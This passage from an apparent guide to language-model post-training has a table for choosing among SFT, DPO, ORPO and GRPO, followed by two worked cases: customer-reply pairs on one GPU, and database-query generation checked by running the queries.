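| Pairs with good chosen answers, and a pretrained model | The pairs | As for SFT | No | SFT, then DPO. ORPO if a single stage matters more than the best result |
| Pairs, and a model that already answers well | The pairs | As for SFT, with saved reference values | No | DPO for one pass |
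| Many prompts and few labels | A reward model or language model that agrees well with people | Enough to generate answers between training runs | Yes, until a second judge sees no gain | Iterative or semi-online DPO |
| Problems that the model sometimes solves | Automatic check | Enough to generate and train together | Continuous | GRPO or online DPO |
| Problems that the model almost never solves | Automatic check, but few successes | Access to a stronger model | Later | SFT on the stronger model's solutions, then RL |

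### Two worked cases

Suppose a company uses an 8-billion-parameter chat model to draft replies to customers. Staff have corrected 3,300 drafts, and each correction gives a pair, with the edited reply as the chosen answer and the draft as the rejected one. The company has one GPU with 80 GB of memory.

SFT on the edited replies is the simplest baseline. DPO can then also use the drafts, and with LoRA it fits easily in the GPU's memory. ORPO is a poor choice here because the model can already chat. If each pair has 800 tokens in total, one pass over 3,000 pairs takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly ten minutes at 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

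The main risk is that many edits change only a few words, which leaves the two answers nearly identical and makes likelihood displacement more likely. The company should train one model with the smallest edits and one without them, then compare samples from both. The remaining 300 prompts serve as the test set, and with that few, a win rate below about 56% could be chance. Later, the company can run another round on new corrections to the trained model's drafts, without a reward model.

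In the other case, a team wants a model to write database queries. The team has 40,000 questions with known results and 16 GPUs. The model writes eight queries for each question, and a program runs them. All eight are right for 10,000 questions, all eight are wrong for another 10,000, and the remaining 20,000 have both right and wrong queries.

Only the mixed questions can produce DPO pairs or a useful GRPO group. One round of DPO on them is a sensible first test. Generating eight queries and training on one pair takes 32nN operations per question, compared with 80nN for GRPO, where n is the query length and N the number of parameters. If accuracy rises on new questions, the team can try both online DPO and GRPO and keep whichever does better for the same GPU-hours.

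For the 10,000 questions that the model always gets wrong, the team should ask a stronger model for solutions, check them by running them, and use the correct ones for SFT. The team should also run every query on a second database with different contents, because a faulty query can return the right result by accident, and RL would then teach the model to write more queries like it.
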